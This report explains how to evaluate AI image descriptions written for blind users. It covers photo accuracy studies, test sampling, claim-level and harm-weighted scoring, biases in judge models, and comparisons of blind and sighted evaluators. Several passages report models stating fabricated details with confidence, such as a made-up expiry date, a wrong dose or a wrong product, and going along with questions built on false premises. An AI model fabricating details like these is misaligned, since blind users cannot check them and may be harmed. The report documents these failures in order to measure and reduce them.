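Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and 54 of the 86 usually needed two or three attempts. Only six people felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a tool had rejected a photograph. One respondent wrote that many users had been blind since birth, "and how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

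Respondents most often encountered errors in which an accurate caption left out critical information. These averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), while completely invented captions came last at 2.66. One person who wanted the colour name of a lipstick might get everything except that. But, as with the harms reported to the AFB, the ranking partly reflects which errors people can notice, and more than half of the respondents rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, used an app that identified canned pears as canned peaches.

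### How blur, framing and rotation affect accuracy

Garg and colleagues then selected 1,859 product photographs from later collections in the VizWiz series. Of these, 729 were clean and 1,130 had flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Four researchers labelled each picture with the product, brand and variety (for example, kidney beans, Great Value, light red). A caption had to get all three right to count as correct. The researchers judged all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written which, because a caption that names the wrong drink can still get a good automatic score if it resembles the right answer.

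| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

A small change in framing could decide whether the models identified a product. In one photo, a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, was blurred and on its side, with half of the "M" out of frame. All four models failed to identify it. In another, the box was still blurred and sideways but the whole "M" was in view, and three of the four succeeded. Models also filled in details missing from the photo. One photo showed a badly framed twelve-pack of Sprite Zero on which the word "zero" was readable. One model called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three called it Pepsi. The language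 prior is a likely cause, since those are real drinks that come in packs of twelve.

To separate the effects of flaws that often occur together, the researchers used logistic regression. This method predicts the odds of a correct caption, which are the probability *p* that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × blur + *b*₂ × framing + *b*₃ × rotation + terms for combinations

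Blur and framing are each 1 if at least two of five online workers reported the problem, and 0 otherwise. Rotation is 1 if two researchers agreed that the product was more than 45 degrees from its natural position. For GPT-4.1, *b*₀ is 4.11, which gives odds of about 61 to 1 on a clean photograph, or 98% accuracy. The coefficient for blur is −2.78, which multiplies the odds by 0.062 and leaves them at 3.8 to 1, or 79%. A 94% cut in the odds is therefore a fall of about 19 percentage points in accuracy. Across all four models, blur cut the odds by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%, but these figures are not falls in accuracy.

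If blur and bad framing affected GPT-4.1 independently, its score with both flaws would fall to 24%. The combination term raises the prediction to 70%, close to the 71% GPT-4.1 achieved on photographs with only those two flaws. Garg and colleagues infer that once a picture is bad enough, further flaws make less difference. Their selection of photographs may also have contributed, because they included one with several flaws only if people could still recognise the product, which favours mild cases.

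The most damaging flaw was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, framing for Gemini and rotation for Molmo. A developer using Molmo could turn each photograph upright before sending it to the model, but a single average over all the flawed pictures would not show that this would help.

### Why the true figures may be higher or lower

Every test needs known answers, but the exclusions probably make the results optimistic, because blind people still get descriptions of the kinds of photographs that were left out. Garg and colleagues dropped photographs that three or more of five workers found unrecognisable, photographs without text, and photographs with more than one product. They also excluded clothing, banknotes, books, printed papers and screenshots, because annotators found it hard to establish the right answer. During labelling, the number of flawed photographs fell from 1,696 to 1,130, apparently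 mostly because it was unclear what they showed, while the number of clean photographs stayed at 729.

In an analysis by Davis and others, cited by Garg and colleagues, only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medication packaging were legible. A test that keeps only legible packaging leaves out more than half of these photographs, where a confident guess at the drug would be most dangerous. The researchers also could not reliably label expiry dates or ingredient lists, so a caption with the wrong expiry date could count as correct.

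Other features of the test instead overstate how often users would be misled. A caption that left out the variety counted as incorrect, as did one that named the wrong variety, so GPT-4.1's 25% error rate on flawed photographs is not a rate of false statements. The prompt asked the models to avoid vague language, which may have discouraged them from admitting doubt. Users can also retake a photograph, as most respondents said they did, whereas the models had only one. Newer phones probably produce fewer blurred pictures, although users can still photograph the wrong side of a tin.

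All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, also evaluated older open models, so their results do not update the product test. Newer models may read blurred print better, so nobody should quote 75% as the accuracy of an app in late 2026. Developers can get a current figure by testing newer models on the dataset that Garg and colleagues released. They should look closely at the results for badly framed photographs. A model can score higher on these by reading the visible part of a label better or by guessing the part outside the frame better, but only better reading makes the description more faithful.

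### Languages, cultures and braille

The Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt team whose work Søgaard described tested models on more than English and American brands. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and chose tasks based on their answers. For one task, they machine-translated 500 VizWiz questions and their reference answers into 34 languages, with human checks. All nine models they tested did worse in these languages than in English. PaliGemma's score fell from 75.6% in English to 16.9% in the other languages, where Qwen2-VL scored highest at 44.9%.

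Part of that fall has little to do with vision, because some models kept replying in English when the question was in another language. The photographs also stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether a model can read a Greek medicine box. In English, PaliGemma scored 75.6%, apparently level with the human workers. But PaliGemma and the runner-up, MiniCPM-V, had both been trained on VizWiz questions, so some of their advantage may come from knowing what a VizWiz answer usually looks like.

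In another task, the researchers used 324 VizWiz photographs with culturally specific content. One reference caption identifies a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane on it, but a model described an elegant coin with a bird in flight, leaving out the value that someone needs to know to pay with it. The researchers read 100 captions from each of the two best models, and about a third were accurate but generic in this way. This problem had little effect on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference captions, on which both models scored within a point of their results on ordinary photographs.

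Some respondents wanted AI to interpret braille, so the researchers turned English sentences into images of braille and added the kinds of flaw found in blind people's photographs. Qwen2-VL's transcriptions averaged 73.8 out of 100 for how closely they matched the original sentences, and the other seven models scored below 10. Training on examples raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to about 85, which suggests that the others had seen too little braille. But a computer-generated image is probably easier to read than a photograph of raised dots on a lift panel, which may be visible only by their shadows.

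### How the mix of photographs changes the score

If a share *c* of the test photographs is clean, the overall score is *c* times the accuracy on clean photographs plus (1 − *c*) times the accuracy on flawed ones. With the results from Garg and colleagues, the same three models can look excellent or poor depending on *c*.

| Clean photographs in the test | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|
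| 100% | 98.5% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 39% (the actual test) | 84.1% | 60.6% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 79.6% | 52.5% | 46.2% |

GPT-4.1 makes about four errors per hundred photographs when 90% of the test photographs are clean, and about twenty when only 20% are. The share of clean photographs can also change which model scores higher. Molmo got five more clean photographs right than Llama, but Llama got 90 more flawed ones right than Molmo. A developer who tested only on clean photographs would therefore choose Molmo, which serves blind photographers worse.

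The 39% in the actual test results from the selection rules and does not measure how often blind people take clean photographs. Before checking by hand for products, Garg and colleagues had 14,398 recognisable photographs containing text. Of these, 2,599 met their standard for clean pictures, 5,432 clearly had a flaw, and the rest fell in between. The right mix for testing an app is the mix of clean and flawed photographs that its own users take.

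### Drawing the sample

A developer should start by asking blind users for permission to keep a random sample of their requests, including abandoned first attempts. A sample of only final photographs would leave out the failures that made people try again. The developer should also cap the number of pictures from each person so that a few heavy users do not dominate the sample. If the app has no users yet, the developer can recruit blind people to photograph whatever they need to know about during an ordinary fortnight.

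The next step is to sort the requests into groups, or strata, that are likely to differ in difficulty or danger.

| Sort by | Groups to separate |
|---|---|
| Task | Reading text, identifying a product, finding an object, operating a control, describing people or a scene |
| Image flaw | None, blur, framing, rotation, glare, several at once |
| Language | The language of the question and the language of any text in the picture |
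| Harm from an error | A wasted minute, lost money or a spoiled meal, injury or illness |
| Answerability | Answerable, too poor to read, detail outside the picture, question based on a false assumption |

The last group, questions based on a false assumption, is easy to forget. For example, a blind man may ask what the pharmacist's sticker says when the box has no sticker. Xiao and colleagues found that models, especially open ones, tended to go along with such mistakes and invent an answer. Pairs of photographs are also useful, such as the tablet box with and without a thumb over the expiry month, because a model should read out the month when it is visible and abstain when it is covered.

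Even with only three languages, the table has more than a thousand combinations of these groups, and filling them all would take far too many pictures. It is more practical to make each group large enough on its own, and then fill only the combinations where an error could injure someone, such as medicine labels with each kind of flaw.

The number of test photographs needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a model gets 75 of 100 photographs right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 points either side, and with 400 photographs it is roughly 4. Showing that dangerous errors are rare takes more photographs. A developer who finds no wrong doses in 100 photographs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 photographs with no wrong doses.

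Privacy makes photos of medicine labels hard to collect. Gurari and colleagues suggested creating artificial versions of the material their filter removed. A developer could print prescription labels for imaginary patients, stick them on real bottles and ask blind volunteers to photograph them at home. The photos would have genuine flaws, and the developer would know the correct dose even when nobody could read it in the picture.

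Because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of dangerous cases than real use does, its raw average does not measure accuracy in everyday use. Suppose medicine labels make up 30% of the test but 5% of real requests, and the model gets 70% of them right and 90% of everything else. The raw score is 84%, and the score weighted to match real requests is 89%. The developer should publish both the weighted score and the 70% score for medicine labels, because someone about to take a tablet needs to know the lower figure.

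Before using the test, the developer should run it once without the pictures and replace questions that models can guess. The developer should also keep part of the set unpublished, as Li and colleagues did with 1,282 of their questions, because models may train on published pictures. Finally, the developer should add new photographs regularly so that the test covers new packaging, phones and uses of the app.

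## Scoring a description claim by claim

After choosing test photographs, a developer has to score the model's descriptions of them. People can do this well but slowly. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) asked art history students to mark every mistake and omission in descriptions of artworks, which took an average of 18 minutes per description. At that speed, comparing ten versions of a model on 1,000 photographs would take 3,000 hours, so most teams use automatic scores.

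### Comparing the wording with a reference

The oldest automatic scores compare a description with a *reference*, another description of the same picture, usually written by a person. METEOR, from 2005, counts the words the two texts share, allowing for synonyms and different word endings. CIDEr, from 2015, compares runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the whole set of references.

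Suppose the reference for the tablet box is "A white box of 6 mg tablets lies on a table, with a sticker saying to take them with food." A description that changes only the 6 to an 8 shares 19 of its 20 words with the reference (95%). Another description reads "The tablets are 6 mg, and the label on the carton tells you to have them at mealtimes." It gets the strength and the food instruction right, but only 6 of its 18 words appear in the reference (33%). METEOR would recognise a few of the synonyms. Comparing runs of four words widens the gap, because the description with the wrong dose still matches 13 of 17 runs and the accurate one matches none. CIDEr's weighting doesn't solve the problem either, because it depends on how unusual a phrase is, not on how much harm an error in it could do.

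This weakness is why Garg and colleagues checked their product captions by hand. Word overlap is even less useful for longer descriptions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measured precision both as the share of a caption's content words that appear in any of three references and by having a model split the caption into claims and check them. The two methods' rankings of the captioning models were almost uncorrelated (−0.018). One model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote around 5,200 characters per caption and began by discussing what the user wanted. Its precision was about 30% by word overlap and 85% by claims.

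*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that scores based on references often reflect the preferences of sighted annotators. They may therefore undervalue descriptions that blind people find more useful, because the style or content is different. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) builds an automatic metric from the preferences of blind and low-vision participants instead. That should reduce the bias, but these preferences cannot train the metric to penalise a wrong dose if the participants cannot check the description against the image.

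### Comparing the text with the image

CLIPScore, from 2021, scores a description without a human-written reference to compare it with. It uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, to convert the image and the description into two lists of numbers. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is high when the picture and the text are about similar things. A description that gives a tablet's dose as 8 mg can therefore score high even when the box in the picture is labelled 6 mg. CLIP also accepts only a limited amount of text, so it can cut off the end of a long description.

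CLIPScore also doesn't take account of the page an image appears on. It would give a description of a church the same score in an article about roofs as in one about building materials, although Kreiss and colleagues found that relevance to the article mattered to blind readers. In *ContextRef* (2023), similarity scores of this kind agreed better with the ratings sighted people gave after seeing the image than with those they gave before, when they couldn't tell whether a description was true.

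*SPECS* (2025) retrains CLIP to reward correct details and penalise wrong ones. Its scores agree with human judgments about as well as open-source scores based on language models do, and take much less compute. A developer can use it to compare many versions of a model during training, but its single score for the whole description doesn't show which detail was wrong.

CHAIR, from 2018, looks for invented objects. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of those that are really in the photograph, and gives two rates:

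CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 25.3% and 47.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. The second rate means that almost half of its captions mentioned something that was not in the image. But CHAIR was designed around 80 kinds of everyday object, such as dogs and bottles, and it ignores colours, numbers and printed text, so misreading 6 mg as 8 mg would not change the score. A caption that mentions almost nothing also scores very well.

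### Precision and coverage for a tube of ointment

In claim-level scoring, a person or a judge model checks each claim against the image, then looks for the needed facts, which someone who knows why the reader took the photograph has listed. The resulting precision and coverage can be combined in a harmonic mean:

precision = true claims / all claims

coverage = needed facts stated correctly / all needed facts

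harmonic mean = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The harmonic mean, which many papers call F1, stays low if either precision or coverage is low.

Suppose a blind woman photographs a tube from her bathroom cabinet to find out what it is and how to use it. She needs four facts, all legible in the photograph: the drug's name, its strength, how often to apply it, and the warning to keep it away from her eyes. The model's description contains eight claims.

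| Claim | Verdict | Does she need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tube contains hydrocortisone ointment | True | Yes |
| The strength is 1% | True | Yes |
| The cap is white | True | No |
| The tube is lying on a towel | True | No |
| The towel is striped | True | No |
| The label says to apply it four times a day | False, it says twice | Yes |
| The ointment inside is white | Uncheckable, the cap is on | No |
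| The packaging is elegant | Opinion | No |

The description states two of the four needed facts correctly, so coverage is 50%. Precision depends on which claims the evaluator counts. Counting all eight gives a precision of 5/8, or 62.5%, and the harmonic mean of precision and coverage is 55.6%. Excluding the opinion raises precision to 5/7, or 71.4%, and the mean to 58.8%. Also excluding the uncheckable claim raises precision to 5/6, or 83.3%, and the mean to 62.5%. Because the same description can get any of these scores, two published precision figures are comparable only if both teams used the same rule.

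Leaving opinions out of precision makes sense because a photograph can't prove them right or wrong. But the evaluator should then report the number of unrequested opinions separately, or a model could add them without affecting its score. To separate opinions from facts, *BalCapRL* (2026) uses a judge model to check whether a person could physically point to what each claim describes in the image, and whether the claim is true. Elegance, for example, fails the first test because nobody can point to it. That test is too strict for some useful statements, such as "no expiry date is visible", so it works better as a first sort than as a final verdict.

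Uncheckable claims should stay in the precision calculation, because a faithful description contains only what the image supports, but practice varies. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* leaves them out of precision, while *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which scores long captions to train a model, does not count ambiguous claims as hallucinations. If the description had said that the ointment was "probably" white, the evaluator would also have to decide whether the caution was justified. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives its judge a good rule for this, which is to accept a hedge when the image is unclear and mark it as an error when the image clearly shows the answer.

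A much shorter description, "Hydrocortisone ointment," makes one claim, which is true, so its precision is 100%. But it states only one of the four facts the woman needs and doesn't tell her how to use the ointment. Its coverage is 25%, and the harmonic mean is 40%.

Coverage can also be measured with questions. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a model receives the caption without the image and answers questions that people have verified. In one example, captions from three methods answered the same 20 of 23 questions but differed widely in length and precision. For the ointment, one question would be how many times a day to apply it, and a model that had only the description would wrongly answer four. The questions have to match the reader's needs, since twenty questions about the towel would give the wrong description a high score. Running the model without any description will again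 show which questions it can guess.

### Making a wrong dose count for more than a wrong cap colour

The long description has a higher harmonic mean than the short one, 59% against 40%, although it states twice the correct dose of the woman's ointment. The harmonic mean gives that error no more weight than a mistake about the colour of the cap.

One solution is to give each false claim a weight, *h*, for the harm it could do. The weight might be 1 for a wasted minute, 3 for lost money or a spoiled meal, and 10 for injury or illness. If *T* is the number of true claims and *U* the number of uncheckable ones, then:

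harm-weighted precision = *T* / (*T* + *U* + the sum of *h* over all false claims)

When every weight is 1, this is ordinary precision with opinions excluded. The table below also includes a third description, which gives the right dose but says the white cap is blue.

| Description | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Harm-weighted precision | Harm-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong dose | 71% | 50% | 59% | 31% | 38% |
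| Long, wrong cap colour | 71% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 73% |
| Name only | 100% | 25% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The two long descriptions have the same ordinary precision, but harm weighting clearly separates them. It also puts the one with the wrong dose just below the description that gives only the name. That ranking depends on the weight chosen. If a wrong dose counted as 5 instead of 10, the long description with the wrong dose would score 48% and rank higher again. The developer should therefore set the weights before seeing any scores, preferably with a pharmacist and some blind users.

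Padding can still hide a dangerous error. If the long description made ten more true claims about the towel, its harm-weighted mean would rise from 38% to 54%, but the woman would still get the wrong dose. So a developer should also publish the number of descriptions per thousand with an error that could cause injury, because padding can't reduce that number. Needed facts can have weights too, so that leaving out the warning about eyes lowers the score more than leaving out the brand.

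*ClaimDiff-RL* already weights errors, but by type. Its judge puts false statements in the most serious class, missing details in the middle and matters of style last, with default weights of 1.6, 1.25 and 1. A wrong dose and a wrong cap colour would both fall in the top class, while an omitted allergy warning could rank below the wrong cap colour. The system was designed for general captions, where the consequences of an error are usually unknown, but they are fairly predictable for a medicine label.

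### DCScore and newer measures

Ye and colleagues, at ByteDance, turned claim-level scoring into an automatic measure called DCScore. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the description into claims and marks each as descriptive or not. Human experts split the reference in the same way.
2. A language model finds the claims in the description that the reference also states or implies.
3. GPT-4o receives the image and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each claim is correct.

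Precision is the number of correct claims divided by all claims. Coverage, which the paper calls recall, is more unusual. If *O* is the number of facts in the reference, *Q* the number that the description matches, and *E* the number of correct extra claims that the reference lacks, then:

recall = (*Q* + *E*) / (*O* + *E*)

DCScore averages two harmonic means of precision and recall, one for all claims and one for only the descriptive claims.

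Counting *E* gives a description credit for true details that the writer of the reference left out, but it also lets irrelevant details make up for missing ones. If the reference for the ointment consisted of the woman's four needed facts, *Q* would be 2 and *E* would be 3 (the cap, the towel and its stripes). Recall would be 5/7, or 71%, although the description states only half of what she needs. Ten more true claims about the towel would raise it to 88%. DCScore suits its original purpose of rewarding thorough descriptions of everything in a picture. An evaluator who wants to know whether a description answered a blind person's question should instead measure the share of needed facts it states.

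DCScore was a clear improvement as a measure of general quality. Ye and colleagues had experienced annotators rate 500 captions, then calculated how closely each automatic score correlated with those ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. DCScore reached 0.66, and the next best measure reached 0.42. METEOR reached 0.36, CLIPScore 0.22 and CIDEr 0.05.

Ananthram and colleagues later tested DCScore on descriptions of paintings, sketches and sculptures, alongside their own measure, PoSh. PoSh converts the description and an expert's reference into lists of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An open language model then checks whether each item in one text appears in the other. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with art history students' judgments.

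| Measure | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5, comparing the two texts | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

DCScore was slightly better on mistakes, and PoSh was much better on omissions. PoSh was also faster, taking about 2 seconds per description compared with 25 for DCScore. But PoSh scored 0.58 at marking the exact words that were wrong, compared with 0.50 for marking words at random, so a measure can rank descriptions sensibly and still be a poor guide to which sentence needs correcting.

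PoSh does not use the image, so it counts a true detail as a mistake if the expert left it out of the reference. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which covers pictures of disasters, addresses this by sorting claims into those that match the reference, contradict it or are not mentioned in it. A judge model then checks the unmentioned claims against the image. The paper reports the strict score alongside more lenient ones, so readers can see how much the gaps in the reference affect the score.

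*VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, October 2026) introduced a measure that needs no reference. For each claim, a detector finds the relevant part of the picture, and a model asked whether the claim is correct estimates how much more likely "yes" is than "no". The final score is the average over all claims, so it resembles precision and does not count omissions.

Roy and colleagues also collected human ratings of 8,735 separate claims, which can be used to test whether a judge model is right about individual details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a correlation of 0.65 with these ratings, VisExMEM's larger version 0.45, and CLIPScore almost exactly zero. Working claim by claim also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation with human ratings of whole descriptions from 0.62 to 0.67. These results are limited evidence about photographs by blind people, because half of the images were AI-generated and GPT-5.6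 Sol may have had an advantage from having split the texts into claims itself.

Human raters also disagree. When seven annotators rated the same claims, their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *VELA* (2025), an automatic measure matched or beat six human evaluators at rating how descriptive long captions were, but did worse at rating their relevance. Matching the average rater is a reasonable target for questions of taste, but it is too low for the number on a medicine tube's label, because a careful person holding the tube can find the right answer.

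### When the judge makes the same mistake as the describer

Most of these measures rely on a judge model, whose errors can be hard to spot because they are often the same as the describer's. Suppose a crease in the tube hides the word "twice", and the describer fills in "four times a day" because that is a familiar instruction. A judge trained on similar text may fill in the same words and mark the claim as true, which inflates the describer's score.

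*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect in tests with known answers. Judges systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The inflation was especially large for models from the same company or family. Using a judge from another company helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. It also cites evidence that a panel of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

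A judge can also identify a visual detail correctly and still accept a claim that gets it wrong. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, took correct answers about images and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the text fluent. They then tested whether judges preferred the original. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed in 30.5% of cases, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, in 23.5%. The researchers also asked each judge about the altered detail directly, and in more than half of the failures it answered correctly. Special training reduced Flex-Judge's failure rate to 14.3%. These are small models, and larger ones probably do better, but the result suggests a simple precaution. The evaluator can first ask the judge, "How often does the label say to apply this?", and then compare its answer with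 the claim.

The comparison needs a capable model as well. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) used a similar separation, in which one model described a video frame without knowing the claim and another decided whether the description supported it. The second model, a small one, rejected all 40 test claims, including one that contained "squirrel" where the description had "squirrel character". After the researcher softened the instructions, it accepted all 40. Testing only one of the two prompts would therefore have given an error rate of either 100% or 0%.

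Some of the judge's biases are unrelated to the image. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour longer texts and their own writing. Claim-level scoring should reduce these effects, because the judge assesses one short statement at a time, but the same model still divides the description into claims. References can also introduce the describer's errors. *CapProbe* (2026) warns that GPT-style models often wrote the references that judges use, which makes the evaluation circular.

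Omissions are harder to judge than false claims, because the judge has to notice what is missing. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 counted errors in the same descriptions, and their counts correlated at 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. When Gemini had no human reference to compare against, its counts per description fell from 1.52 to 0.97 for hallucinations and from 0.80 to 0.44 for missing facts. A developer who stopped using references would therefore seem to have improved the model, even though the descriptions were the same.

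The two judges also agreed less about the better captioning models. For hallucinations, their correlation was 0.65 on captions from the starting model and about 0.46 on those from the two trained versions. *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests that the remaining errors were subtler. If so, a judge that worked well on an earlier model may be less reliable on an improved one and will need to be checked again.

### Auditing the judge with sighted people

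People usually check the judge by reviewing some of its decisions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's decisions and found 87% of them correct. That is accurate enough to compare models whose error rates differ widely, but not to approve an individual description of a medicine label. The experts reviewed only the hallucinations and missing facts that Gemini had reported, so the 87% doesn't measure how many errors Gemini missed.

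An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor can see the judge's label while deciding, because seeing it makes it easy to agree. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one author reviewed 719 of a judge's decisions with the labels visible and accepted 718. Yet a second version of the judge, given less information about the experiment, agreed with the original on only 90% of a separate set of 1,799 decisions. The task was simpler than checking a long description, because the judge only had to compare each answer with a known truth.

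A better audit includes claims that the judge accepted and claims that it rejected, and hides the verdicts from the auditors. Two sighted people check each claim against the full-size photograph, with "cannot tell" as an option, and a third settles disagreements. If the developer has the product, or printed the label for an imaginary patient, the auditors should use the product or label itself to establish the right answer.

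Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 claims and rejects 100, which suggests an error rate of 10%. The auditors check a random sample of 100 accepted claims and find 5 false. They also check all 100 rejected claims and find 80 false.

estimated false claims = 900 × 5/100 + 80 = 125

The error rate is therefore about 12.5%. The judge was right about 95% of the claims it accepted, but it missed 45 of the 125 false ones, or 36%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors found among the accepted claims. Checking more accepted claims would make it more precise.

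False claims about doses may be too rare to turn up in a random sample. The developer can plant some by changing 6 mg to 8 mg in correct descriptions and counting how many the judge catches. This is quick, but it will probably overstate how many real errors the judge catches, because planted errors differ from those the describer tends to make. Only the describer's own mistakes can reveal a weakness that it shares with the judge. People should therefore check every claim about a dose, an allergen or an expiry date in the test set, whatever the judge decided. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also advises calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers, so the developer has to repeat the audit whenever either one changes.

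## Dividing the judging between sighted and blind evaluators

A developer should recruit both blind and sighted evaluators and ask them different questions, because blind people know what they need from a description and sighted people can check it against the photograph.

Researchers who study audio description, the spoken narration of what happens on screen, already work this way. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), eight sighted raters compared narration with the frames of 42 videos, while blind and low-vision listeners judged whether it told a coherent story without being intrusive. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) used sighted experts because they had to rate factual accuracy, among other qualities.

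### How the two groups rated the same answers

Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* that most studies of answers to visual questions had used sighted evaluators. They recruited 20 blind or low-vision (BLV) people and 20 sighted people to judge answers from the same set of 360. The BLV evaluators were aged 21 to 75, and 16 of them were totally blind. The photographs and questions came from VizWiz, and each question had three answers: one from a person experienced in describing images for blind people, one from OpenAI's GPT-4V and one from Google's Gemini.

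The researchers compared four conditions:

| Evaluators | What they had besides the question and answer | How they rated truth |
|---|---|---|
| BLV | Nothing | Plausibility |
| BLV, with a description | A brief description of the photograph by crowd workers | Plausibility |
| Sighted, without the image | Nothing | Plausibility |
| Sighted, with the image | The photograph | Correctness |

Each evaluator ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions. They then rated 36 more answers, each to a different question, as "not", "partially" or "very" relevant, helpful, fluent, and plausible or correct. Interviews followed.

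All four groups ranked the experts and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because those answers contained more information. The groups' ratings differed more than their rankings. Sighted people who had the photograph rated Gemini significantly lower than the other two for helpfulness and correctness, explaining that its answers contained errors. The BLV groups found the answers from all three sources highly plausible (mean 0.84 out of 1, standard deviation 0.28).

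The difference between the two groups' scores is not meaningful, because sighted evaluators judged correctness and blind evaluators judged plausibility. In the condition with a description, blind evaluators had more context but often still couldn't check the answer. For example, a brief description might mention a packet of cheese without giving the date on it.

In the interviews, BLV evaluators said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressed uncertainty made it seem less correct. Answers from GPT-4V and the experts often expressed uncertainty about blurry photographs. Gemini's answers seldom did, and the BLV evaluators trusted them even though they were short. One user in the dataset asked for the expiry date on some non-dairy cheese. The expert and GPT-4V replied that they couldn't read it, while Gemini gave the date as "06 05 2023". That date is implausible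 because the photograph was taken in 2015 or earlier, but a listener who didn't know the photograph's age would have had no reason to doubt it.

The blind evaluators were better placed to judge which details were useful. They rated Gemini's short answers as more relevant than GPT-4V's, which might describe a shirt's surroundings when the question was about the shirt's colour. They were also tired of being told that their photographs were blurry, unless the blur explained why there was no answer. They did not object to length in itself. In a preliminary survey, eight BLV people preferred experts' long answers to crowd workers' very short ones 75% of the time, but ranked the short ones higher when the question was about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

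Huh and colleagues found that sighted people who can't see the photograph are a poor substitute for blind evaluators, though using them would be cheaper. Blind and low-vision evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible, and extra details less relevant, than sighted evaluators did. Sighted people who can't see the photograph still lack years of experience listening to descriptions.

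Both models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. The plausibility result will probably still hold for newer models, because a better model does not give a blind listener any new way to check its remaining errors.

### Why errors go unnoticed

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* that blind readers can believe a description even when it clashes with everything around it. They observed six blind Twitter users reading 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that software wrote the captions and would sometimes make mistakes. The captions could also open with expressions of doubt such as "I'm not really confident".

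In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message. Another tweet linked to a New York Times article about the treatment of gay people in Italy. Its picture showed two copies of the statue of David, one with an arm around the other, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. A participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. These participants noticed the mismatch between the caption and the tweet, but they assumed a detail was missing and supplied it themselves.

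People's actions can also differ from what they say about their trust. The woman who imagined the older skateboarder said she only half trusted the captions and had her daughter check pictures before sharing them. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted Clinton's picture, believing it showed a skateboarder.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired people read ten tweets with captions. Participants trusted captions that didn't match their tweets almost as much as those that did, 1.9 against 2.0 on a three-point scale. Some participants were also told that there was an 80% chance the caption was right, others that there was a 20% chance it was wrong, and others read similar statements without numbers. Stressing the chance of error lowered trust in the mismatched captions from 2.0 to 1.8, and numbers worked no better than words.

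That effect is small, and some of the wording worked against it. When the software's confidence was very high, the version meant to stress error began, "There's no way I'm wrong about this." One caption with that opening described a horse on a green field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course.

Blind evaluators might do better with the object in their hands. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 blind people 15 grocery items to identify at home with a phone app. The items included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and two flavours of the same sparkling water. After each photograph, the app named a product and the participant decided whether the name was right. Everyone went through the items twice.

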